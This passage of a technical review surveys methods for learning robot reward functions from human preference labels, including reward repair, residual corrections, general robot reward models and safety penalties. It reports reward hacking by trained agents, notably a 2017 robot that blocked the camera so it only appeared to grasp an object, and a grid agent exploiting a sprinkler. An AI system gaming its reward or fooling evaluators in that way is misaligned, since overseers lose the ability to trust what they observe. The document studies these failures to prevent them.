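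Merker and colleagues therefore change the robot's starting belief before it asks anything. The robot uses a method from their earlier work to sort the features into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those neglected in the demonstrations, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its belief about the second, and sets the third near zero. A language model judges which features are irrelevant.

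The standard method and the new one both choose the pair of clips with the highest information gain. With the standard starting belief, the first questions partly serve to undo false conclusions. With the corrected belief, almost all the uncertainty lies in the neglected features, so the robot automatically picks clips that differ in those features. An optional message tells the operator which feature to look at.

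In two simulated scenes where a program answered the questions, correcting the starting belief gave rewards 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The measure is the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Asking about the neglected features without correcting the starting belief worked less well.

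They then used the learned rewards to choose paths for a real arm carrying a knife past a stove and a cat. After ten standard questions, the best-ranked paths still took the knife much closer to the cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat, and closer to the stove when they had neglected the stove. With the corrected belief, the paths avoided both. When the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, the standard method and random questions both did about as well as the new method.

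Merker and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the recorded paths from which the robot drew its questions. The paths varied widely in blade direction, but few stayed clear of both the cat and the stove. Questions can't reveal a preference for a behaviour that appears in none of the clips, however the robot chooses them. Merker and colleagues also note that the stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge and still register a comfortable distance. The designer had picked a poor reference point, as with the brick in Popov and colleagues' early design, and comparisons expressed in terms of that feature can't correct it.

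In a separate study with a simulated arm carrying coffee, twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each method. The corrected belief and the message each improved the learned reward, and the two together worked best. The message also reduced reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. The test was favourable because the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the list itself, and it sometimes wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded good information.

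If a message leads an operator to consider only the distance to the laptop, the operator's answers give no information about how to trade that distance off against keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the message helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. It might be sensible to start with narrow questions and then widen them, but the researchers haven't tested such a schedule.

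Real robots also create a coverage problem that simulations avoid. Showing an operator arbitrary behaviour on a real arm is unsafe, and a filter that blocks dangerous motions leaves only acceptable ones to compare. Merker and colleagues used simulated clips for this reason, citing a finding by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy that reward models trained on such filtered data give too much reward to behaviours that people reject. For the peg, the training data would include simulated clips of the arm striking the post, even if the real robot has never done so.

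### Faults that the operator can't see

More labels don't help if the labels are wrong. In 2017, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human comparisons of clips. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasps, and the reward model learned this preference correctly.

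The error here is in the evidence given to the operator, in which the robot only appears to hold the object. Accuracy on held-out labels would be high, because new viewers would make the same mistake. Labelling throughout training wouldn't help, because the operator would reward the illusion again in each round. Asking for reasons might even strengthen the illusion, because the operator would sincerely answer that the robot was holding the object.

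OpenAI's researchers dealt with this case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera would help in the same way with the peg, since a peg behind the post can look from the front as if it were inside. A hand-written check has an advantage here if it uses the simulator's true positions, which don't depend on where the camera is.

### Operators who disagree

A learned reward can also fail when the people who label the data want different things. Suppose 60% of the operators in a workshop prefer a fast insertion that scrapes the rim and 40% prefer a slow, clean one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their labels gives the fast insertion a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. This difference correctly predicts the split in the labels, but a policy trained on the reward will use the fast insertion every time, because any difference, however small, makes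 it the better choice. The robot will then never use the insertion that 40% of the operators prefer.

Training a separate reward model for each operator solves this in principle, but it requires many labels from each operator and produces a separate policy for each, which somebody has to check. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices that need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. The paper's method, PREC, sorts users into a small number of groups, which the deployer chooses, and learns one reward model and one policy for each group.

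Users in PREC label single clips as good or bad. Before using any labels, the program trains a shared network on everyone's recordings to predict how the robot's state will change at the next step. This gives it a description of the robot's motion that labelling mistakes can't affect. It then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels.
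2. Refit each group's reward model, mainly to the labels of its own members.

Each group's fit also gives a small weight to users outside the group, so that a small group doesn't overfit to its few members. Once the groups stop changing, the program trains each group's policy on the shared recordings.

The tests used 30 scripted users and four simulated walking and running robots. In each environment, the users judged clips by a weighted mix of three qualities, such as energy efficiency, steady posture and regular gait, and each user had different weights. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips, depending on the robot.

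With five groups, PREC sorted the users considerably better than the alternatives. Its silhouette score averaged 0.54, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, even though that alternative had direct access to the three qualities behind the users' judgements. The score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer users are to their own group than to the nearest other one. With two groups, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

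Policies for three or five groups of users also satisfied users better than a single shared policy or a separate model for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. This broadly held when the researchers corrupted 16% and then 28% of the labels. Separate models did badly because 50 or 100 noisy labels are too few to fit a model well.

Grouping can still leave some people poorly served. On the simulated four-legged robot, satisfaction averaged 0.47 out of 1 overall but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. The experiments involved no real people or robots, and real preferences may not reduce to three fixed qualities.

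### General robot reward models

Several groups have trained large reward models on data from many robots and tasks, so that an engineer could describe a task in words and get a reward without collecting new labels. Broad training data should help with causal confusion and poor coverage, since a coincidence is unlikely to hold across a million recordings. Results from two 2026 models show how well this works.

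In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates at each frame how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether the robot has succeeded.

The training data contain two main kinds of label. In recordings of successful demonstrations, the progress label is just the fraction of the video that has elapsed. This doesn't work for failed attempts, so the model also learns to choose the better of two videos. The researchers generate these pairs without asking anybody to compare them:

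- a successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task, and more progress beats less;
- a video that matches the instruction beats one of a different task;
- a video played forwards beats one in which part of the action runs backwards.

The mismatched instructions are meant to prevent a form of causal confusion in which a model rewards any competent-looking movement. The failed attempts improve coverage. In an ablation on new scenes, a version trained only on progress had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Adding the comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64, although the paper's text gives 0.66. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order.

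Another common measure, the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos, was nearly the same for the version trained only on progress (0.93) and the full model (0.94). A model that just scored later frames higher would do very well on this measure, so it is a poor test of whether a reward can tell success from failure.

Liang and colleagues also trained real robots with these rewards. About 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took some 45 minutes, raised a general-purpose policy's success rate at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%. The same procedure reached 55% with RoboReward, an earlier model that scores a recording from 1 to 5. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, the new reward raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between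 the two reward models is suggestive on the bowl task and much clearer on the pot task.

RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The training program treated that score as a success and ended the episode, which reinforced the mistake. This is direct evidence that errors in a general reward model can misdirect a robot, even over a short training run.

The same evidence doesn't show how well ROBOMETER would hold up against a more thorough search. The reinforcement learning only steered a pretrained policy among behaviours it could already produce, and it ran for just 10,000 steps, as many as *PEBBLE* uses for exploration before the first label. The researchers also trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, using a version of the reward model trained on far fewer recordings. These policies learned two to four times faster than with a sparse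 reward. But the researchers chose tasks that policies could already learn almost perfectly from a sparse reward, so the experiment measures learning speed and gives little evidence of whether longer training would expose errors in the reward model.

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) addresses inconsistency within the training labels. The labels come from GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which scored individual videos from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The model did the same for written answers to questions about the videos. In 20% of pairs, the loser of the comparison had the higher score.

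The method, called POISE, treats the comparisons as correct and changes the scores as little as possible to match them. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so POISE replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to get 1, 3, 3 and 5. This removes every contradiction from the training labels, but if a comparison is wrong, POISE carries the error over into the scores.

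On 7,030 human-labelled test examples, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 78.0 out of 100 overall, against 78.1 for GPT-5-mini and 67.8 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Most of the 10-point lead over RoboReward comes from adding comparisons to the training data, since a model trained on the uncorrected labels scored 77.1. RoboReward was trained only to give scores, but comparisons determine half of the overall score. On scoring a robot's progress, the task RoboReward was built for, the new model scored 76.0 against 74.1 for the same-size RoboReward model, and a larger RoboReward model beat both with 78.0.

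Correcting the labels had a clearer effect on consistency. The model's scores and comparisons agreed on 72% of test pairs, up from 65% with uncorrected labels. They still conflicted on more than a quarter of the pairs, so an engineer could get a different ranking depending on which output the training program uses.

Wang and colleagues used the model to guide a program that generates videos of robots doing tasks. Three people compared the results with videos guided by RoboReward, and the new model's videos won about 69% of 68 comparisons. Generated videos don't have to obey physics, however, and the researchers didn't use the model to train a robot, so no policy could find behaviour that the model overrates.

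General models have so far helped less with the other failures. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ROBOMETER can't detect contact forces or the stability of a grasp until they have a visible effect, and that they didn't train it to recognise safety-critical states. It evaluates a video from as few as eight sampled frames, so it could easily miss a brief scrape. A hand that blocks the camera could presumably fool ROBOMETER, as one fooled people in 2017.

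ROBOMETER's training doesn't account for disagreement between operators. Its comparisons mostly record which attempt got further with the task, so two clean-looking insertions should score about the same even if an operator prefers one of them. An engineer could fine-tune the model on local labels. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, its rank correlation on that dataset rose from 0.44 to 0.80. But their labels concerned success and failure, so the experiment doesn't test whether fine-tuning can teach the model an operator's preferences.

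## Adding a learned correction to a hand-built reward

A reward model that starts with no knowledge of the task has to learn things an engineer could have written down in a minute, such as that a peg in the hole is better than a peg in the air. A residual design keeps the hand-built reward and trains a network only to correct it:

reward = hand-built term + learned correction

Training on preference labels works as before, except that each clip's summed reward now includes both the hand-built term and the correction, and training updates only the correction. If the hand-built term already ranks two clips the way the operator does, the correction can stay near zero.

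Adding a learned correction to a hand-built reward doesn't restrict what the total reward can be, because any reward equals the hand-built term plus some difference. It saves labels only if the difference is easier to learn than the whole reward. This is probably true for the peg, because the straight-line distance is badly wrong in one region, beside the post and below the rim. A correction that subtracts reward there would fix the ranking, while a full reward model would also have to learn that closer and deeper are usually better.

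The hand-built term can also make the early labels more useful, because it draws the robot towards the object from the start and so the first clips already show behaviour worth comparing. *PEBBLE* needed a separate exploration phase to get such clips. But if the hand-built reward is wrong in many places, the correction has to undo those errors before it can add anything, and it may be as complicated as a full reward.

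### A limit on the correction

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward for taking action a in state s as

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + c(s, a, r₀(s, a)),

where r₀ is the hand-built term and c is the correction. The correction network receives the hand-built value as an input. It can therefore learn a simple rule, such as subtracting reward wherever r₀ is high, without working out from the positions what r₀ measures. The correction comes from three small networks, each ending in a tanh function that keeps its output between −1 and 1. The rest of the procedure follows *PEBBLE* without its exploration phase.

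The argument for keeping the correction small is statistical. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, the designer believes the true reward follows a normal distribution centred on r₀ with variance v. The most probable reward given the labels is then the one that minimises

preference loss + c²/(2v).

Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty with the tanh limit. When the hand-built reward is badly wrong, the squared penalty discourages a large correction but still allows one if enough labels support it, while the tanh limit rules it out regardless of how many labels support it.

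The scale of the hand-built term therefore matters. Cao and colleagues report standardising it in their experiments by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which they estimate during training. The table applies only the division to the peg, since subtracting the mean shifts every value equally. It uses the correction that most favours the mouth of the hole over parking.

| Reward per step | Parked beside the post | At the mouth of the hole | Seated |
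|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10 mm, no correction | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 10 mm, largest correction | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Standard deviation 20 mm, no correction | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 20 mm, largest correction | −2 | −1 | 1 |

With a standard deviation of 10 mm, the hand-built reward gives parking 2 units more per step than waiting at the mouth. The correction can subtract at most 1 unit from parking and add at most 1 to waiting at the mouth, so it can cancel the difference but not reverse it. With 20 mm, the difference is only 1 unit, and the correction can reverse it. In the 10 mm case, the reward model can do no better than predict a 50:50 split between clips of the two behaviors, even if the operator chooses the mouth every time and provides more labels.

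Even a tie between parking and a failed attempt is a large improvement. In the 100-step episode used earlier, with the correction at its limit, parking returns −300 and an attempt that succeeds with probability p returns −300 + 360p on average, so trying is better at any success rate above zero. Without the correction, trying was better only if the success rate was above 56%. With the correction at half its limit, that threshold is 28%.

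At 10 mm, the climb from the table still creates a learning trap, though a shallower one, even with the largest correction. The tip gets about −3.5 a step at the top of the climb, 45 mm from the bottom of the hole, compared with −3 for staying parked. At 20 mm, the trap disappears because the same point gets about −1.2, compared with −2 for parking.

The standard deviation of the distances depends on where the robot has been. It is larger when the robot has moved over the whole workspace than when it has mostly stayed in one place, and a larger standard deviation shrinks the hand-built term and gives the labels more influence.

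An appendix to the same paper instead divides the hand-built term by its standard deviation only if that deviation exceeds 1. Under this rule, the peg result depends on the units. In millimetres, the gaps are the same as in the table. In metres, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the term is not scaled and parking leads by only 0.02 a step. The correction can shift that difference by up to 2, a hundred times as much. Cao and colleagues say this scaling did not affect any of their reported experiments, because their hand-built rewards were already small. Their results therefore come mostly from cases where the correction was large enough to override the hand-built term. An engineer who uses the design should first work out the largest error in the hand-built term that labels might need to correct.

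### Results on robot tasks

Cao and colleagues used eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot arm pressed a button, swept a puck into a hole, opened a door or unlocked a door. In two others, a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot walked. The last two repeated the button and puck tasks with camera images. A scripted teacher supplied between 500 and 10,000 labels per task, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

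The starting term came from one of three sources: a hand-written formula, code from the language model GPT-5, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. For the arm, the formula was the negative sum of the distances from gripper to object and from object to goal. Learning was generally faster with a correction added to any of the three than with *PEBBLE*. On the door-unlocking and button tasks, training on the starting term alone reached at most 60% success. Adding the correction raised success to 100%, even when the formula measured only the gripper's distance to the object.

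The best evidence that a correction needs fewer labels comes from reducing them from 50 to 5 every 5,000 steps, for a total of about 500. *PEBBLE* then fell below 60% success, while corrections to the hand-written and GPT-5 rewards stayed at 85% or above. The correction to the reward from demonstrations did worse, probably because the demonstrations covered too few situations.

The starting term also gave some protection against bad labels on the button task:

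| Labels | No starting term | Hand-written | GPT-5 | From demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, mostly on close pairs | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% reversed | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% reversed | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

The top row builds on *PEBBLE* and the other rows on a different preference-learning method, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The hand-built term doesn't depend on the labels, so it keeps guiding the robot when some labels are wrong. But success still roughly halves when the share of reversed labels rises from 10% to 15%.

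Cao and colleagues also gave the method deliberately bad starting terms. Using random numbers as the starting term did little harm. Reversing the sign of the hand-written formula made the reward favour keeping the gripper away from the button. An ordinary learner made no progress with this reward, but with the correction the arm reached 100% success. Because the correction network receives the hand-built value, it can learn that low values accompany the preferred clips. The combined reward agreed with nearly all the true preferences within 50,000 steps. The robot also recovered on the door-unlocking task, but it learned more slowly than with *PEBBLE*, so the bad starting term increased the number of labels needed there.

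A reversed formula is an unusual error because it contains all the information in the original. GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker is closer to a real design fault. It adds a speed term to two posture terms, so a robot standing still at the right height receives half the maximum reward. The learned correction has to cancel part of this reward for standing still before the robot can learn to walk. Training converged more slowly with this reward than with a simple penalty for leaning over.

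On the button task, the paper compares two ways of improving a reward network trained on demonstrations. When the researchers continued training the same network on preference labels, success levelled off at 20%. When they froze it and trained a separate correction, success reached 100%. The fine-tuned network stopped learning because its gradients collapsed almost to zero when the training loss changed from matching demonstrations to matching labels. This is good evidence for freezing an earlier learned reward, but it doesn't test hand-written formulas.

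Only one experiment used human labels. Five volunteers provided 400 comparisons between clips of an arm opening a window, and the arm again learned faster with the correction than with *PEBBLE*. The screen showed each clip's total true reward to help the volunteers with pairs they were unsure about, which may have made their labels more accurate than an operator's would be.

For the physical tests, the researchers trained policies in simulation with scripted labels and ran them on a Franka Panda arm without further training.

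| Task and training steps | *PEBBLE* | With a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a cube, 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Pushing a cube, 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Pushing a cube, 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Picking up and moving a cube, 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Picking up and moving a cube, 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

Cao and colleagues say that each figure averages 100 trials, although some of their other results, such as 93.3%, can't come from 100 trials. The gap on the picking task is far too large for this discrepancy to matter. A trial succeeded if the cube, or the gripper in the reaching task, ended within 5 cm of its target, a much looser tolerance than any insertion task allows.

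For pushing and picking, the hand-built term was the distance from gripper to cube. The scripted teacher's true reward also contained a term for that distance, so the hand-built reward was incomplete but not wrong. These trials show that labels can supply what a hand-built reward leaves out, but they didn't test whether labels can correct one that encourages a shortcut.

### Repairing a reward that leads the robot astray

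Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from hand-built rewards that produce very poor behaviour. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also learns an additive correction, but it changes both the pairs that the operator compares and the loss that fits the correction. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
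2. Record episodes from this policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller or a rough imitation of a person.
3. Ask for preferences between pairs with one episode from each policy.
4. Refit the correction to all the labels collected so far.

If the trained robot parks the peg in every episode, its recordings are nearly identical and comparing them reveals little. Even a clumsy reference policy, scripted to lift the peg to the mouth of the hole and press down, gives the operator something else to choose.

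To fit the correction, the method sorts the pairs by whether the original hand-built reward agreed with the label. Let g(A) be the total correction over episode A. The loss is

loss = preference loss
+ λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over the pairs where the hand-built reward agreed
+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred episode)² over the pairs where it disagreed.

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy, computed from the hand-built reward plus the correction. The λ₁ term discourages any correction to episodes in pairs that the hand-built reward already ranked correctly. In pairs it ranked wrongly, the λ₂ term penalises corrections to the preferred episode. Raising the preferred episode's reward or lowering the rejected one's could fix the ranking, and the preference loss alone treats these options equally. The λ₂ term steers training towards lowering the rejected episode's reward.

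In the peg example, parking returns −2,000 and waiting at the mouth returns −4,000. Suppose the operator prefers waiting. If training corrects the order by adding 41 points to every step at the mouth, waiting returns 100. A successful insertion spends 10 steps at the mouth and 90 in the hole, so its return rises from −400 to just 10, and the robot would do best by waiting at the mouth for the whole episode. If training instead subtracts 21 points from every parked step, parking drops to −4,100 and the other two returns don't change, so insertion ranks first, waiting second and parking last.

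Lowering the rejected behaviour works best when the hand-built reward's only fault is that it overvalues some behaviours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this is true of most known cases of reward hacking, and it is true of parking. The method doesn't strictly require this, because both λ values are 10 divided by the number of agreeing pairs, so their influence fades as those pairs accumulate. In further tests, the method also repaired rewards that undervalued good behaviour, though it needed more labels on one task.

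One well-chosen comparison can be enough to correct a hand-built reward's top choice. In a small example, a robot chooses once among n options. The hand-built reward ranks a bad option first and the best option second, while the reference policy always takes a mediocre one. The operator prefers the mediocre option to the bad one, so the method lowers the bad option's reward, and the best option ranks first after a single label. Comparing options at random would take n/2 labels on average to include the bad one.

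The method can also stop too early, because beating a weak reference doesn't show that a policy is good. Suppose the new top option beats the reference but isn't the best available. The operator's next label agrees with the hand-built reward, so the loss discourages further changes and the best option stays undiscovered.

### What the theory and benchmarks support

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret for one variant of the method. Cumulative regret is the total true return that the compared policies lose, relative to the best policy, over T rounds. The bound grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average loss per round. An earlier method that learns from preferences without a hand-built reward has the same growth rate. The theorem therefore shows that the variant is not much worse than the earlier method in the long run, but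 doesn't prove that a hand-built reward saves labels.

The bound assumes that an episode's return is a weighted sum of known features and that the method searches, when necessary, for the pair of policies whose comparison would be most informative. That search is impractical with neural networks, so it was left out of the experiments, and the bound doesn't cover them.

Another theorem doesn't require that search. It assumes error-free labels, based on regret, for every pair of episodes that the trained and reference policies can produce. Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it must be at least as good as the reference. By definition, it then has zero regret under the repaired reward, so its regret is no higher than the reference's. With these labels, the repaired and true rewards must rank the episodes the same way, so the trained policy's regret under the true reward is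 no higher than the reference's either. The experiments don't fully meet these conditions because their simulated labels were noisy and based on return.

Three of the four benchmarks are Pan and colleagues' simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood-glucose control. The fourth is a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. None is a robot-arm task, and the closest to robotics is the traffic simulation, which involves a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

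Each round used 361 labels for the grid and traffic benchmarks, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the epidemic. After two rounds, reward repair had a much higher true return than every alternative on every benchmark except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. With nine runs per method, it significantly beat every alternative in at least one round on the other three benchmarks. No alternative significantly beat it on any benchmark once labelling had begun.

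These label budgets are large for a person. Two rounds on the epidemic task use 12,482 comparisons of complete episodes, all labelled by a program. However, each round pairs every one of 79 recordings from one policy with every one of 79 from the other, so an operator could settle all 6,241 pairs by ranking the 158 recordings.

Replacing the reference policy with an untrained one left performance largely unchanged. With the peg, though, random motion would almost never reach the mouth of the hole, so a scripted reference still seems safer. On the glucose task, policies trained on the repaired rewards for much longer than those used during the repair eventually got worse.

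### Whether the ordinary preference loss is enough

Cao and colleagues fit their correction with the ordinary preference loss and compare clips from the robot's own training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when the hand-built reward is badly wrong, and they tested a version of the residual method to support the point.

The learned correction did poorly on the tomato grid, where the hand-built reward also credits the agent for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. The trained agent went straight to the sprinkler, so its episodes differed mainly in how many tomatoes it passed on the way. From these episodes, the correction learned to assign value to the tomatoes on that route. The next policy took the same route, and the agent never explored the other half of the grid.

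That failure has more to do with the choice of episodes than with the loss. To isolate the loss, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the comparisons with the reference policy but went back to the ordinary loss. Training became less stable and the true return fell on all four benchmarks. On the grid, the labels mostly favoured the reference, so the ordinary loss raised the reward for whatever the reference did, and the agent copied its incomplete route. When they added the new loss to the residual method, it still needed more labels than full reward repair on every benchmark except traffic. On these benchmarks, both the new loss and the comparisons with the reference policy helped.

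The direct comparison between the two methods is weaker evidence than the experiment that changes only the loss, because the researchers changed several things in the residual method. They used PPO instead of SAC, and whole episodes or long sections of them instead of 50-step clips. They kept the tanh limit but don't mention rescaling the hand-built reward. If that reward's values were large, the limit alone could have prevented the correction from reversing a wrong ranking, as in the peg calculation, whatever loss they used.

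However, the ordinary loss can sometimes recover from a badly wrong reward. On the button task, it recovered completely from the reversed formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the residual method did well on robot tasks because the hand-built rewards there led to real progress towards the goal. This explanation fits the distance formulas but not the reversed one.

A better explanation may be whether any of the robot's own clips show behavior worth preferring. An arm that learns from a reversed reward still moves around early in training, and some short clips will happen to bring it closer to the button. The agent on the grid went to one place and stayed there. The parked peg is more like the sprinkler case than the reversed-reward case, because the robot settles in one spot and its clips become nearly identical. An engineer facing this problem should probably include reference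 attempts in the comparisons, whichever loss they use. Neither paper tests this on an arm whose reward encourages parking.

The experiments with random starting rewards also had different results, but they used different kinds of randomness. Random numbers, which largely average out over a clip, did little harm to the residual method on the button task. Reward repair failed to reach near-optimal performance on the grid when it started from a randomly initialised neural network, which consistently rewards particular behaviours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning a reward from scratch if nobody can write an informative one.

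### Rewriting the hand-built term

If the hand-built term is wrong, the designer can also replace it during training instead of relying on the correction to override it. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) automates this with two general-purpose AI models, so no human provides labels or writes the formula.

GPT-4.1 mini writes the formula from a description of the task and the available measurements, proposing four versions in each of five rounds. After the initial round, Ni and colleagues keep the version that agrees with the largest share of the preference labels collected so far. This takes no extra training, because each version only has to score recorded clips. They found that training a policy on each version and keeping the version whose policy completed the task most often could favour shortcuts, such as driving in a nail with the handle of the hammer.

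The labels come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model that receives images of the start and goal and a few frames from each of two clips. It picks the clip that gets closer to the goal, or makes no choice, and estimates the progress in each frame. A separate network trained on these answers supplies the second part of the reward. Its loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that pushes its rewards to follow the estimated progress, which helps the network identify which frames mattered.

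As Ni and colleagues describe it, this network learns to predict the labels without the formula's score added to its output, so it is closer to a second complete reward than to a correction of the first. The program limits each part to between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds them with equal weight. The formula can therefore favour one state over another by at most 1, and the learned part can oppose it by the same amount, which is enough to at least cancel any single mistake the formula makes.

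The simulated tests covered seven arm tasks with rigid or hinged objects and three with cloth, rope or water. On the seven arm tasks, the combination averaged 99.0% success with 500 labels per task. The benchmark's own dense rewards averaged 99.3%, and the best competing automatic method, which also has a language model write reward code, averaged 75.5%. The results for each part alone are more informative:

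| Task | Rewritten formula alone | Learned part alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100.0% |
| Pressing a button | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| Hammering a nail | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Average of all seven arm tasks | 83.4% | 59.0% | 99.0% |

Each simulated result averages only three training runs, but the gains on the button and hammer tasks are large. Rewriting the formulas also helped considerably, since the initial versions averaged 53%. Without the progress estimates, the learned part averaged 42% instead of 59%. On the cloth, rope and water tasks, the learned part alone did better than the formula alone, and the combination again did best. Larger AI models didn't make the combination unnecessary. On the hammer task, a stronger model raised the formula's success from 54.0% to 54.7%, and another raised the learned part's from 49.3% to 62.6%.

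Ni and colleagues then ran the policies on a UR5 arm, with 20 trials per task. With the combined reward, the arm opened a drawer in 90% of trials, turned a dial in 70% and hammered a nail in 80%, while the best alternatives reached 80%, 45% and 35%. It also folded cloth with an average error of 3.2 cm, against 4.5 cm for the best alternative, and straightened a rope to 84% of its full length, against 73%. The improvement in hammering is clear, but the drawer difference, 18 successes against 16, is too small to be meaningful. The alternatives didn't include either of the other two correction methods.

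When labelling pairs of clips, Gemini chose the clip with more progress 51.5% of the time, chose the wrong one 15.0% of the time and declined to choose in the rest. It was therefore wrong in about 23% of the pairs where it made a choice, a higher error rate than the 15% of reversed labels that badly hurt the residual method on the button task. If Gemini's mistakes were mostly on pairs with nearly equal progress, they would do less damage than random reversals, which also affect easy pairs.

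A more basic limitation is that the researchers instructed the model to prefer whichever clip ends closer to the goal image, so a smooth insertion and a rough one should score the same. They also made the arm transparent in the images so that it wouldn't distract the model. If the arm struck the post on the way to a successful insertion, the label wouldn't reflect the collision, and another part of the reward would have to penalize it.

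## Safety penalties in a combined reward

Operators can't easily judge contact force from a video clip, and a distance formula ignores it, so a hybrid reward often includes a safety penalty. The size of the penalty is hard to choose because a small one may not change what the robot does, and a large one can stop the robot from attempting the task.

### What a penalty does to the peg example

Suppose every insertion attempt loses P points to a force penalty, because even a good insertion presses the peg against the hole, while a peg resting on the table loses nothing. An attempt that succeeds with probability p then returns 3,600p − 4,000 − P on average, and parking still returns −2,000. Trying is better only if

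p > (2,000 + P) / 3,600.

The table gives this threshold for the original distance reward. The last column uses the repair from the previous section, which subtracts 21 points from every parked step and lowers the total for parking to −4,100.

| Penalty per attempt (P) | Success rate needed, original reward | Success rate needed, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0% |
| 400 | 67% | 8% |
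| 800 | 78% | 19% |
| 1,200 | 89% | 31% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 42% |

With the repaired reward, even a robot that never fails should park once the penalty exceeds 3,700 points, up from 1,600 before the repair. An engineer who first removes the shortcut from the distance term can therefore set a much larger penalty.

A more selective penalty, P, applies only when the robot rams the peg against the rim. Suppose the robot can insert the peg in two ways, both of which always seat it. The quick way takes 10 steps to line up and rams the rim in 10% of attempts, so its expected return is −400 − 0.1P. The careful way takes 20 steps to line up and never rams the rim, so its return is −800. The careful way has the higher return only if P is above 4,000. If P is 1,000, the quick way's expected return is −500, so the best policy still rams the rim in one attempt out of ten. If the quick way rammed the rim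 in only 1% of attempts, P would have to exceed 40,000 for the careful way to be best.

A penalty of 4,000 points makes care worthwhile for a skilled robot, but it also worsens the learning trap for an unskilled one. A careful robot never incurs the penalty. If a beginner rams the rim in half its attempts, it loses an average of 2,000 points per attempt. That exceeds the 1,600-point limit, so under the original reward the beginner scores higher by parking than by trying, whatever its success rate. Under the repaired reward, it still has to seat the peg in 53% of its attempts before trying scores higher than parking.

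### The smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task reward is. Their answer, apart from a minimum that rarely matters, is

penalty = (R_max − R_min) × D / C.

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards the robot can receive for a step. D is the longest average episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. As in the comparison of quick and careful insertions, an unsafe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward over a safer one. It raises the chance of an unsafe ending by at least C, so its expected penalty is at least C × P larger.

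Their smallest example has a start state from which the robot can reach a goal in two moves or an unsafe state in one. Each move earns a reward of −1, except that entering the unsafe state subtracts the penalty instead. With a penalty of 1, the unsafe route totals −1 and the safe route −2, so the best policy takes the unsafe route. The routes tie when the penalty is 2, which matches the formula: (0 − (−1)) × 2 / 1. Randomness in the moves lowers C and raises the required penalty. At C = 0.5 the required penalty at least doubles, and at C = 0 the robot's choices don't affect safety, so no penalty helps.

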